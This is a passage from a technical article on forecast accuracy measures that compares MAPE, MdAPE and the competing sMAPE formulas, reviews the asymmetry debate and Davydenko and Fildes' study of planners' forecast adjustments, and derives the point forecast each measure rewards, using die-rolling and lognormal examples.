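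The sizes of the errors in the worse half of the forecasts don't affect the median, even when those errors aren't outliers. A method could double all of them, including ordinary errors on products with high sales, without changing its MdAPE.

A compromise is to keep most of the errors but give the extreme ones less weight. Tayman and Swanson (1999), in *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, tested averages of this kind, known as M-estimators, on county population forecasts. They argued that MAPE overstates the error of such forecasts and found that M-estimators did so less. Whether MAPE overstates the error depends on the question. A few counties with huge percentage errors raise the average, so MAPE describes a typical county poorly, although many readers interpret it that way. A planner in one of those few counties would still want to know about the large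 errors. Tayman and Swanson conceded that M-estimators are harder to interpret, and ease of interpretation is one of the main reasons for using MAPE.

### Scales with an arbitrary zero

Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the APE of a forecast and can change which of two forecasters has the lower MAPE. On two days the temperature is 1°C and 20°C. One forecaster predicts 2°C and 20°C, and another predicts 1°C and 24°C. In Celsius, the first has a MAPE of 50% and the second 10%. In Fahrenheit, the figures are 2.7% and 5.3%, so the first now has the lower MAPE. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from an online forecasting textbook, notes that people often overlook this problem, whereas the division-by-zero problem is well known.

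Percentage errors are consistent on the kelvin scale because it has a true zero, but they are not very informative. Ordinary weather is so far from absolute zero that the second forecaster's miss of 4 degrees is an error of only 1.4%. For temperatures, reporting the error in degrees is simpler.

Machine-learning researchers can create an arbitrary zero without noticing. They often standardise a series before training a model, subtracting its average so that the new values lie around zero. Percentage errors on the standardised values are largest when the original series was close to its average. Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly see MAPE used on series with values between −1 and 1, both in papers at leading AI conferences and in journals. Those papers' authors apparently think of MAPE as a generic error measure for time series.

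Percentage errors can be misleading when values are close to zero, even if the zero is meaningful. Profit, for example, has a clear zero but is usually a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a firm's revenue is forecast at 101 and its costs at 97, and the actual figures are 100 and 98. Each forecast is off by about 1%, but the profit forecast is 4 and the actual profit is 2, an error of 100%. If the firm had made a loss, the formula would still give a number, but few people would know how to interpret an error of 100% of a loss.

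### Errors at seasonal peaks

MAPE can mislead even when every actual value is well above zero. *Error measures* rewrites it as a weighted average of absolute errors:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{y_{T+h}}\,|e_h|$$

MAPE divides each absolute error by the actual value, so an error of a given size counts least when sales are highest.

Suppose a toy shop sells 50 units a month from January to November and 1,000 in December. One forecast misses December by 300 units and is exact for every other month. A second forecast is exact for December but misses each of the other months by 5 units. The first has a single APE of 30%, which gives a MAPE of 2.5%. The second has eleven APEs of 10%, which give a MAPE of 9.2%. By this measure, the first forecast is more than three times as accurate, though its errors total 300 units and the second's total only 55.

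For most shops that ranking is backwards. The toy shop earns most of its money in December, when 300 unsold or missing toys matter far more than 5 in a quiet month. An electricity company has a similar problem, since it needs enough capacity for the hours of highest demand. Weighting each error by one over the actual value suits decisions where costs depend on the proportional error in each period and every period is equally important. Some decisions are like this, but people who choose MAPE because it is easy to read have seldom checked whether theirs is.

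### Do experts improve sales forecasts?

Many companies let their staff adjust the forecasts a statistical program produces. A planner may know, for instance, that a large customer is about to run a promotion. Davydenko and Fildes studied whether such adjustments help, using records from a European manufacturer of household and personal care products, and found that the answer depended on the error measure.

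The data covered 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007. Each of the 6,882 cases consisted of a statistical forecast one month ahead, the final forecast after any adjustment, and the actual demand. Staff changed 4,779 of the forecasts, or 69%, raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. A typical increase was about 51%, and a typical decrease was about 25%.

Only 271 cases, or 4%, had zero demand, so the data set was not intermittent. Davydenko and Fildes had to exclude those cases from the percentage measures. They also tried excluding every case with demand below 10 units, as an earlier study had done, but many APEs above 100% remained. A fixed cut-off removes actual values that are small in units, but an APE becomes extreme when the actual value is small compared with the error. For example, a case with a forecast of 500 and actual demand of 20 passes the cut-off and has an APE of 2,400%.

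The results for the adjusted cases were as follows. In each cell, the first figure is for the statistical forecast and the second is for the adjusted one.

| Forecasts | MAPE | MAPE, 2% trimmed | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 38.85% → 61.54% | 30.98% → 40.56% | 25.48% → 20.65% |
| Lowered | 70.45% → 45.13% | 48.71% → 30.12% | 23.90% → 17.27% |
| All adjusted | 47.88% → 56.85% | 34.51% → 37.22% | 24.98% → 19.98% |

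Lowering forecasts reduced the error on all three measures. Whether raising them helped, and therefore whether the adjustments helped overall, depends on the measure. Overall, the staff's adjustments reduced MdAPE by a fifth but increased MAPE, with or without trimming. Trimming 2% of the cases lowered the MAPE of the adjusted forecasts by about a third, so a few extreme percentages accounted for much of the average.

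Both verdicts correctly describe the same errors. The adjustments brought the forecast closer to actual demand in 57% of cases, and the median percentage error fell. But a minority of the upward adjustments led to very large percentage errors, which raised the mean.

Outliers are only part of the explanation. Raising a forecast tends to help when demand turns out high and hurt when it turns out low, and MAPE gives more weight to errors in months of low demand. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 150 in two different months. If demand is 200 in the first month and 50 in the second, the error shrinks by 50 units in the first and grows by 50 in the second. The mean absolute error stays at 75 units, but MAPE rises from 75% to 112.5% because the percentage error falls by 25 points in the first month and rises by 100 in the second.

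Davydenko and Fildes found this pattern in the company's data. For each product, they calculated the rank correlation between actual demand and the improvement in absolute error. The correlation averaged about 0.47 for upward adjustments and −0.44 for downward ones. MAPE therefore makes upward adjustments look worse than they were and downward ones look better, and trimming does not remove this bias.

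To avoid dividing by actual demand, they divided the MAE of the adjusted forecasts by that of the statistical forecasts for each product, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. On this measure, the adjustments reduced error by 10% overall, by 4% for raised forecasts and by 29% for lowered ones. This is better evidence than MAPE of whether the planners brought forecasts closer to demand in units, though it comes from one company and from forecasts only one month ahead. It also doesn't show whether the improvement was worth the planners' time, particularly for the upward adjustments, which were the most common and achieved little.

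A company that judged its planners by MAPE might have told them to stop raising forecasts, but might have encouraged them to raise more if it had used MdAPE. Davydenko and Fildes still expected most organisations to insist on MAPE or a similar measure. They advised forecasters there to aim for a good score on the organisation's measure, but to use a more suitable one to find out what was really happening.

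## The asymmetry of MAPE and the symmetric version

At the European manufacturer, MAPE made the planners' upward adjustments look worse than they were. Forecasters have complained since the 1980s that MAPE penalizes over-forecasts more than under-forecasts, and some proposed a "symmetric" version, sMAPE, to fix this. The complaint is hard to assess because critics have used "asymmetric" for three different properties, only two of which MAPE has.

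Hyndman traces the history of this criticism in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog Hyndsight. The earliest complaint Hyndman knew of was by Armstrong, who wrote in 1985 that MAPE "has a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". Armstrong and Collopy repeated the point in 1992, and Makridakis took it up in 1993. Hyndman and Koehler's 2006 paper, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, mistakenly said that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily. The paper defines error as actual minus forecast, so its positive errors are under-forecasts. In the blog post, Hyndman corrected this to over-forecasts and guessed that the two of them had been treating forecasts that were too high as positive errors.

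### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

For a given actual value, MAPE treats over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size alike. If actual sales are 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an APE of 10%. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed this out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, and Koehler did so again two years later.

Makridakis considered a different comparison, in which the actual value and the forecast are swapped. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the APE is 50/150, or 33.3%. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, the APE is 50/100, or 50%. Both errors are 50 units, but the over-forecast has the higher APE. STATWORX, a data consultancy, rejects this as evidence of asymmetry because the swap changes the actual value as well as the direction of the error.

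For a given actual value, over-forecasts and under-forecasts of the same size have the same absolute percentage error (APE). But forecasters have to choose a forecast before they know the actual value, so for them the forecast is the fixed number. With a forecast of 100, actual sales of 150 give an APE of 33.3% and actual sales of 50 give 100%. The over-forecast has the larger percentage error because MAPE divides by actual sales, which are lower in that case.

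The remaining argument is that MAPE limits the penalty for under-forecasts but not for over-forecasts. With positive data, the lowest sensible forecast is zero, which has an APE of 100%, while a forecast of 1,000 for an actual value of 100 has an APE of 900%. STATWORX answers that larger under-forecasts are impossible, which doesn't mean that MAPE gives the possible ones too little weight. Absolute errors have the same lopsided range, since a sensible forecast can't be more than 100 units below sales of 100, and few people call MAE asymmetric for that reason. MAPE differs from MAE in that its limit for under-forecasts is 100% in every period, however much the shop sold.

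In 2025 the practitioners' journal *Foresight* ran a special feature on sMAPE. It opened with *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025), which recounted the history forty years after Armstrong's remark. The editor's preview mentioned a possible incentive to bias forecasts low. In the previous issue, the opinion piece *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry* (Bower, 2025) had argued that other factors influence forecasters' behaviour far more than metric asymmetry does. That is plausible for a planner under pressure from a sales target, but less so for a program that tunes its forecasts only to minimise MAPE.

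### The symmetric formula

The symmetric absolute percentage error (sAPE) divides the error by the average of the actual value and the forecast, ignoring their signs, and sMAPE is the average of the sAPEs over the horizon:

$$\text{sAPE}_h = 100 \times \frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h|T}|}{(|y_{T+h}|+|\hat{y}_{T+h|T}|)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{sAPE}_h$$

Swapping the actual value and the forecast changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. Makridakis's two cases therefore both score 50/125, or 40%.

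For the product going out of sale, the calculation is:

| Step h | Actual | Forecast A | sAPE of A | Forecast B | sAPE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 9.5% | 80 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 10.5% | 40 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 33.3% | 9 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 66.7% | 2 | 0% |
| sMAPE | | | 30.0% | | 13.7% |

B is still well ahead, though by less than on MAPE, where A scored 40% and B 12.5%. Most of the change comes from the last month, when A's forecast was twice the actual sales and its error is now 66.7% instead of 100%. B's under-forecasts in the first two months score slightly higher, at 22.2% instead of 20%. The naïve forecast's score falls the most, from a MAPE of 1,444.5% to an sMAPE of 105.5%, because sAPE can never exceed 200%.

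### Competing versions of sMAPE

The formula above is one of several called symmetric MAPE. The formulas are identical apart from a factor of two when every actual value and forecast is positive, but they can differ greatly when some are negative.

According to Hyndsight, Armstrong's 1985 version, the "adjusted MAPE", divided by the plain sum of the actual value and the forecast, with no absolute values:

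$$\frac{200\,|y-\hat{y}|}{y+\hat{y}}$$

Flores proposed half of Armstrong's measure in 1986. In 1993 Makridakis took the absolute value of the sum and named the result the symmetric MAPE, without crediting Armstrong. In 2000 Makridakis and Hibon reported the M3 competition, a successor to the M-competition, and returned to Armstrong's formula, again without credit. In an unpublished 2004 paper, Chen and Yang took the absolute value of each term before adding, as in the sAPE formula. They left out the multiplier of 100, so their scores run from 0 to 2.

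The table shows each version's range in per cent and its score for two bad forecasts of an actual value of 100.

| Version | Error divided by | True range | Forecast of −150 | Forecast of −300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong; M3 competition | half the sum | no limit either way | −1,000% | −400% |
| Flores | the sum | no limit either way | −500% | −200% |
| Makridakis | half the absolute value of the sum | 0 upwards, no limit | 1,000% | 400% |
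| Chen and Yang | half the sum of absolute values | 0 to 200% | 200% | 200% |
| Halved form of Chen and Yang | the sum of absolute values | 0 to 100% | 100% | 100% |

Several of the inventors misstated the range of their formula. Armstrong gave it as 0 to 200, Makridakis and Hibon as −200 to 200, and Flores thought the halved version could not exceed 100. None of these limits holds. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is −99, their sum is 1 and the error is 199, so Armstrong's formula gives 39,800%. If the forecast is −101, the sum is −1 and the formula gives −40,200%.

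A program can forecast negative sales by extending a falling trend. Suppose monthly sales have been 80, 60, 40 and 20. A straight line through them gives a forecast of 0 for the next month and −20 for the month after. If the shop sells 15 units in that second month, Armstrong's formula gives −1,400%, Makridakis's gives 1,400% and Chen and Yang's gives 200%. The −1,400% is particularly harmful because it lowers the average error, so an absurd forecast improves the method's score. Negative forecasts are more likely at long horizons because the program extends the trend further. Replacing negative sales forecasts with zero before scoring them avoids the problem.

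When the data are negative, Armstrong's formula can rank a bad forecast above a perfect one. If the actual value is −10, an exact forecast scores 0 and a forecast of −30 scores −100%. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that it is odd for an "absolute percentage error" to be negative.

Goodwin and Lawton found a related fault in sMAPE, which can fall as the absolute error grows. In the Makridakis row of the table, the forecast of −150 misses by 250 units and scores 1,000%, whereas the forecast of −300 misses by 400 and scores only 400%. Under that formula, the score rises without limit as the forecast falls from 100 towards −100, then drops towards 200% as the forecast falls further. Chen and Yang's version removes the reversal but gives every negative forecast of a positive value a score of exactly 200%.

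Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the M3 formula omitted the absolute values because all the series were positive. But Hyndman reports that some of the forecasts in the competition were negative, so the choice of formula affected the results. He tried every definition and could not reproduce the published figures. He considers Chen and Yang's version clearly the most sensible, "if the sMAPE is to be used at all".

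The confusion extends to software documentation. permetrics' *SMAPE*, a documentation page for a library of accuracy measures, lists four variants to remove the ambiguity. It credits Armstrong with the version that uses absolute values and says the M3 competition also used it, which contradicts Hyndman's account of both. The factor of two probably causes more trouble in practice than the absolute values. A's sMAPE of 30.0% becomes 15.0% in the halved form, so a reader who does not know which form a program uses cannot judge from the score how good the forecast is.

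### Ratios and differences

For positive values, sAPE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. Write $r = \hat{y}/y$ and divide the top and bottom of the formula by $y$:

$$\text{sAPE} = 200\,\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{\hat{y}+y} = 200\,\frac{|r-1|}{r+1}$$

Now let $u = \ln r$, so that $r = e^u$, and multiply the top and bottom by $e^{-u/2}$:

$$\text{sAPE} = 200\,\frac{|e^{u/2}-e^{-u/2}|}{e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}} = 200\left|\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\hat{y}}{y}\right)\right|$$

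A forecast of half the actual value and a forecast of twice the actual value both have an sAPE of 66.7%, because halving and doubling change the logarithm of the forecast-to-actual ratio by the same amount in opposite directions. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. For small errors, the sAPE is therefore close to 100 times the size of the logarithm, and so close to the ordinary APE. For large errors, it flattens out.

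| Forecast as a multiple of the actual value | APE | sAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 1/10 | 90% | 163.6% |
| 1/3 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 200% | 100% |
| 10 | 900% | 163.6% |
| 100 | 9,900% | 196.0% |

This kind of symmetry makes sMAPE penalize under-forecasts more than over-forecasts of the same size, as the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 show. If actual sales are 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10 units out, but the under-forecast scores 10.5% and the over-forecast 9.5%. The difference is trivial for small errors but grows quickly. If $p$ is the error as a fraction of the actual value, an under-forecast scores $200p/(2-p)$ and an over-forecast $200p/(2+p)$. The under-forecast therefore scores 1.67 times as much as the over-forecast at an error of 50%, and three times as much at 100%. Goodwin and Lawton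 called sMAPE "far from symmetric", especially when errors are large.

No measure can be symmetric in both differences and ratios. If actual sales are 100 and the measure penalizes equal differences equally, forecasts of 50 and 150 tie. If it also penalizes equal ratios equally, forecasts of 50 and 200 tie. Then 150 and 200 must tie too, although 200 is plainly the worse forecast.

*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey for machine-learning researchers, incorrectly states that overestimates and underestimates of the same magnitude contribute equally to sMAPE, and presents this as an advantage over MAPE. MAPE does have this property when the actual value is the same.

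In *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) plotted the forecasts that give equal scores around an epidemic curve. They found that forecasts with an sMAPE of 100% lie at three times the curve and at a third of it. They concluded that sMAPE strongly favours large forecasts and that MAPE is fairer because it grows equally above and below the curve. They also rejected Armstrong's claim that MAPE favours low forecasts. However, their plots hold the actual values fixed, so they do not show what happens when the forecast is fixed and the actual value is uncertain.

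The same caution applies to Hewamalage and colleagues' suggestion that sMAPE may tend to select models that forecast slightly too high. When actual sales are 100, sMAPE is higher for a forecast of 90 than for one of 110. But swapping the forecast and the actual value leaves sMAPE unchanged, so a forecast of 100 scores 10.5% if sales turn out to be 90 and 9.5% if they turn out to be 110. For a fixed forecast, then, over-forecasting produces the larger error. The forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE depends on the whole predictive distribution.

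Tabataba and colleagues' own results show this flattening. They compared six configurations of one epidemic model on the number of new influenza cases in the peak week of the 2013–14 season. For one region of the United States, the MAPEs ranged from 290% to 490%. Under-forecasts can contribute at most 100% each, so averages that high must come largely from forecasts several times too big. The sMAPEs of the same configurations ranged only from 90% to 104%. The configuration with the best MAPE was about 30 percentage points better on MAPE than the one with the best sMAPE, and 0.3 points worse on sMAPE. The 0.3-point gap is close to a tie, and it comes from a single season in a single region, so it would be rash to choose a model based on it.

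### Actual values of zero

Many people choose sMAPE because MAPE is undefined when an actual value is zero. Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, which tests models that forecast people's daily step counts, screen time and sleep up to eight days ahead from phone and wearable data. They note that sMAPE remains defined when the recorded step count is zero, as it often is on sedentary days.

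It also let them compare quantities with different units. For forecasts eight days ahead, their best general model, a neural network called PatchTST, had an RMSE of 631 steps, 21 minutes of screen time and 34 minutes of sleep. Its sMAPEs were 26.4%, 18.4% and 6.8%. The error for sleep is larger than for screen time in minutes but much smaller as a percentage, since people spend more time asleep.

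On the sedentary days themselves, though, sMAPE is defined without being informative. If the actual value is zero and the forecast is any other number $f$, then:

$$\text{sAPE} = 200\,\frac{|0-f|}{0+|f|} = 200\%$$

When the actual value is zero, symmetric MAPE gives a forecast of 50 steps and a forecast of 5,000 steps the same score, 200%. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, lists this among the shortcomings that make the measure "either unnecessary or dangerous".

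Suppose the shop in the example sells nothing in the fourth month, while the forecasts remain 4 from A and 2 from B. Both forecasters score 200% for that month, even though B was closer. The comparison therefore depends on the other three months, in which A's sMAPE is slightly lower, and the overall sMAPEs become 63.3% for A and 63.7% for B. With two units sold in the fourth month, B's sMAPE was less than half of A's.

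In sMAPE, a forecast of zero for an actual value of zero gives 0 divided by 0, so the analyst needs a convention. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* mentions leaving such terms out, treating them specially or adding a small constant to the denominator. Adding a constant makes the term zero because the numerator is zero. Counting the term as zero is reasonable in sMAPE because the term is undefined only when the forecast was exactly right, whereas doing so in MAPE can hide a large error.

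The treatment of weeks in which the actual value and the forecast are both zero can reverse a ranking by sMAPE. For example, a spare part might sell one unit in 20% of weeks and nothing in the rest. One forecaster always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. The first is right in 80% of weeks and scores 200% in the others, so the sMAPE is 40% if correct zeros count as zero error. The second scores 200% in the weeks without sales and 0% in the others, for an sMAPE of 160%. If the analyst excludes the weeks in which both values are zero, the first forecaster's sMAPE rises to 200% because only the wrong forecasts remain. The second's stays at 160%, so the second forecaster now ranks first.

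Actual values slightly above zero also cause problems. STATWORX argues that sMAPE does not solve them, because the forecasts are usually small too, which keeps the denominator small. The score can't exceed 200%, but tiny differences can change it greatly within that range. A forecast of 0.02 scores 66.7% if the actual value is 0.01 and 200% if it is 0. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) reports that sMAPE was unstable for this reason on both of its data sets. The researchers replaced the denominator with one that includes a constant of 0.1.

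Hewamalage and colleagues describe a modification of this kind that Suilin introduced in 2017:

$$\frac{200\,|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(|y|+|\hat{y}|+\varepsilon,\; 0.5+\varepsilon)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

When the actual value and the forecast add up to 0.5 or less, the denominator is 0.6. The forecast of 0.02 for an actual value of 0 then scores 6.7% instead of 200%. Larger forecasts change little. For an actual value of 0, a forecast of 4 scores 195% and a forecast of 100 scores 199.8%. Hewamalage and colleagues object that the right threshold depends on the scale of the series. A cut-off of 0.5 has a negligible effect on sales that reach 1,000 but a drastic one on a series that lies between 0 and 1. The cut-off also makes the score depend on the units, as does adding a constant to MAPE's denominator.

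### The case for sMAPE

sMAPE's upper limit is an advantage when one period could otherwise dominate the average. In the earlier variation on the example, the shop sold 0.2 of a case in the last month, and the MAPEs rose to 490% for A and 237.5% for B. The sMAPEs would be 58.6% and 54.7%. Over a twelve-month horizon, no single month can add more than 16.7 points to the sMAPE. But the limit also makes sMAPE almost the same for a forecast that is 100 times too high as for one that is 1,000 times too high, and that difference matters if the forecast determines an order.

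Treating the actual value and the forecast interchangeably suits comparisons in which neither number has priority, such as two laboratories' measurements of the same sample. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen used this idea to justify symmetric MAPE in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*. They asked why one should divide the error by the average of the two values instead of, say, the larger one, since that would also make the score independent of units and avoid infinite scores.

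Their answer starts from the observation that records are imperfect too. Both the recorded value $x$ and the forecast $y$ approximate some true value $v$ that nobody knows. Kreinovich and colleagues looked for the smallest relative error $\varepsilon$ that would allow both numbers to be approximations of the same $v$. If $x$ is the smaller of the two, it must be at least $v(1-\varepsilon)$, and $y$ must be at most $v(1+\varepsilon)$. Rearranging gives:

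$$\frac{y}{1+\varepsilon} \le v \le \frac{x}{1-\varepsilon}$$

A suitable $v$ exists only if the left side is no greater than the right side, which means $y(1-\varepsilon) \le x(1+\varepsilon)$, or:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{y-x}{x+y}$$

The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is therefore the halved form of sAPE. For 100 and 150 it is 0.2, because both differ from 125 by exactly 20%.

The derivation works for non-negative values and gives the halved form a clear meaning, but it is less convincing as a reason to judge forecasts this way. A shop's sales records are usually far more accurate than its forecasts, and a manager wants to know how far the forecast was from actual sales, not from a point halfway between the two. When Kreinovich and colleagues apply the same reasoning to absolute errors, they get half the difference between the two numbers, because the method always attributes the difference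 equally to both.

The paper also argues that sMAPE explains why the geometric mean is often a good way to combine two forecasts, but it mistakenly claims that the geometric mean has the smallest total sAPE from both. For forecasts of 1 and 4, the geometric mean is 2, which has an sAPE of 66.7% from each and a total of 133.3%. Choosing either 1 or 4 gives a total of 120%. The slope is zero at the geometric mean, as the proof shows, but that point is a maximum. Because sAPE rises more slowly as the error grows, matching one forecast exactly and missing the other badly gives a lower total than missing both by a moderate amount.

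Hyndman doubts that the long dispute over symmetry has been useful. He writes in the Hyndsight post that whether symmetry matters, and whether to use percentage or absolute errors, depends entirely on the problem. A baker who loses as much on an unsold loaf as on a missed sale needs a measure that treats forecasts of 90 and 110 loaves alike when customers want 100. An investor may well consider forecasting half the actual share price as serious a mistake as forecasting double.

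Under-forecasts and over-forecasts often have unequal consequences, and then neither kind of symmetry is desirable. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that sMAPE's heavier penalty on under-forecasts could make it attractive where under-forecasts are worse. But the formula fixes the ratio between the two penalties, at about 1.1 to 1 for errors of 10% and 3 to 1 for errors of 100%. A hospital that loses five times as much from a missing dose as from a surplus one would do better to multiply its under-forecast errors by five.

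## Which forecast each measure rewards

Each measure has an optimal point forecast, which is the number that minimizes its expected value under the predictive distribution. These numbers usually differ, so two forecasters who agree completely about the future should still report different forecasts if their managers use different measures. For the part that occasionally sold in bulk, the mean of 11 and the median of 5 were both reasonable forecasts as long as nobody had specified a measure.

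### The mean and the median

Let Y be the future value and c the forecast. The expected squared error splits in the same way as the MSE did earlier:

$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-c)^2$$

The expected squared error of a forecast c is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between c and the outcome's mean. The variance does not depend on c, and the squared difference is zero when c equals the mean. Forecasting the mean therefore minimizes expected squared error. It also minimizes RMSE, because taking the square root does not change which forecast has the lowest error.

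For absolute error, suppose the forecaster raises c by a small amount δ. The error grows by δ if the actual value turns out at or below c, and shrinks by δ if it turns out above. The expected absolute error changes by:

$$\delta\,[P(Y \le c) - P(Y > c)]$$

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as the actual value is more likely than not to exceed the forecast. It stops doing so at the median, which is therefore the optimal forecast for MAE.

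For the part, forecasting the mean of 11 gives an RMSE of 16.7 and an MAE of 9.8, while forecasting the median of 5 gives an RMSE of 17.7 and an MAE of 8. If the bulk order were for 600 units instead of 60, the mean would rise to 65 but the median would still be 5.

The same argument applies to unequal penalties. If a hospital penalizes each unit of under-forecast five times as heavily as a unit of over-forecast, raising the forecast by a small amount δ reduces the penalty by 5δ when demand exceeds the forecast and increases it by δ otherwise. Raising the forecast lowers the expected penalty until the chance that demand exceeds it falls to one in six. The optimal forecast is the 5/6 quantile of demand, the level that demand has a five-in-six chance of not exceeding.

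### Percentage errors

Regrouping the earlier formula for the expected APE of a forecast c gives:

$$E[\text{APE}] = 100\int_0^\infty |y-c|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The expected absolute percentage error (APE) is an expected absolute error in which the density of each possible value is divided by that value. Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, so expected APE is lowest when the forecast is the median of the reweighted distribution, whose density is proportional to f(y)/y. Gneiting calls this the median of order −1. Dividing by y gives low values more weight, so the optimal forecast for MAPE is never above the ordinary median.

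Gneiting derives this from a more general theorem. If an analyst multiplies an error measure by a weight that depends only on the actual value, the optimal forecast becomes the same feature (mean, median or quantile) of a distribution reweighted in the same way. Squared percentage error is squared error with the weight 1/y², so the optimal forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution, E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²].

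The result for APE needs the total of f(y)/y to be finite, so it does not cover the distributions with an infinite expected APE.

### Rolling a die

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, illustrated the problem with an ordinary die. Each roll stands for one period's demand, and the forecaster has to give the same forecast every time. Nobody needs to estimate anything, because the predictive distribution is known exactly. The expected scores are:

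| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 2.50 | 59.2% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 2.27 | 1.83 | **51.7%** | 59.8% |
| 3 | 1.78 | **1.50** | 60.8% | 47.5% |
| 3.5 | **1.71** | **1.50** | 71.0% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 1.78 | **1.50** | 81.1% | **46.2%** |
| 5 | 2.27 | 1.83 | 109.7% | 51.6% |

For rolls of a fair six-sided die, RMSE is lowest when the forecast is the mean, 3.5. MAE is at its lowest for any forecast from 3 to 4, because every number in that range is a median of the six faces. MAPE is lowest at 2, and even a forecast of 1 has a lower MAPE than the mean.

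To find MAPE's answer without trying every forecast, give each face a weight of one divided by its value:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Running total | 1 | 1.5 | 1.833 | 2.083 | 2.283 | 2.45 |

The weights add up to 2.45. Their running total passes half of that, 1.225, at the value 2, so 2 is the weighted median. The forecast that minimizes squared percentage error is lower still, at 1.64.

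A post on the SAS blog lists the alternatives to APE that Kolassa and Martin tested with the die, and each can reward a biased forecast. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual value makes 5 the optimal forecast, and capping each APE at 100% makes it 3.

The best forecast for sMAPE is 4, which is too high on average. Raising the forecast from 3.5 to 4 increases the sAPE for rolls of 1, 2 and 3 by 8.9, 12.1 and 13.2 points. It reduces the sAPE for rolls of 4, 5 and 6 by 13.3, 13.1 and 12.6 points, which is slightly more in total. A roll of 1 adds the least because its sAPE is already above 110%, where it rises more slowly as the forecast increases. Forecasting 4 instead of 3.5 lowers sMAPE by less than one point, while forecasting 2 instead of 3.5 lowers MAPE by 19 points.

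### Lognormal values

A die is symmetric, while sales and prices often have a long tail of high values. A common model for them is the lognormal distribution, where μ and σ² stand for the mean and variance of ln Y. Its optimal forecasts have simple formulas:

| Measure | Optimal forecast | With μ = 1 and σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | exp(μ + σ²/2), the mean | 4.48 |
| MAE | exp(μ), the median | 2.72 |
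| MAPE | exp(μ − σ²) | 1.00 |
| sMAPE | exp(μ), the median | 2.72 |

For MAPE, write x for ln y. Dividing the density by y multiplies it by $e^{-x}$, so the exponent becomes:

$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - x = -\frac{(x-(\mu-\sigma^2))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The reweighted distribution is therefore also lognormal, with the same σ² but a log-mean of μ − σ² instead of μ. Its median is exp(μ − σ²).

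Kolassa uses the case μ = 1, σ² = 1 to show how far apart the answers can be. The best forecast for RMSE is about four and a half times the best forecast for MAPE. The actual value has an 84% chance of exceeding the MAPE forecast. The expected scores of the three forecasts are:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.48 | 5.87 | 3.43 | 197% | 77% |
| 2.72 | 6.13 | 3.06 | 113% | 70% |
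| 1.00 | 6.83 | 3.60 | 68% | 94% |

A forecast of zero would have a MAPE of exactly 100%, so it would beat both the mean and the median.

The gaps depend on σ, which measures the forecaster's proportional uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, the mean is 0.5% above the median and the MAPE forecast is 1% below it, differences that few firms would notice. When σ is 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median and the MAPE forecast is 22% below it. The gaps usually grow with the number of steps ahead, because uncertainty does.

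In the lognormal case, the optimal forecast for MAPE is also the mode, the value where the density is highest. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, describes the optimal MAPE forecast as roughly the mode for skewed distributions in general. Kolassa calls the match a coincidence, and it fails for other distributions, such as the one with density $ye^{-y}$, whose mode is 1. Dividing that density by y leaves $e^{-y}$, whose median is ln 2, so the optimal MAPE forecast is about 0.69.

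### What sMAPE rewards

Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) describes sMAPE as a "complete mystery" in this respect and gives that as a reason to avoid it. No general formula as simple as the others is available, but calculus supplies a condition. When the forecast c rises slightly, the sAPE for an actual value y changes at a rate of 400y/(c + y)², upwards if y is below c and downwards if it is above. At the best forecast these rates balance, so c must be the median of a distribution with density proportional to:

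$$\frac{y\,f(y)}{(c+y)^2}$$

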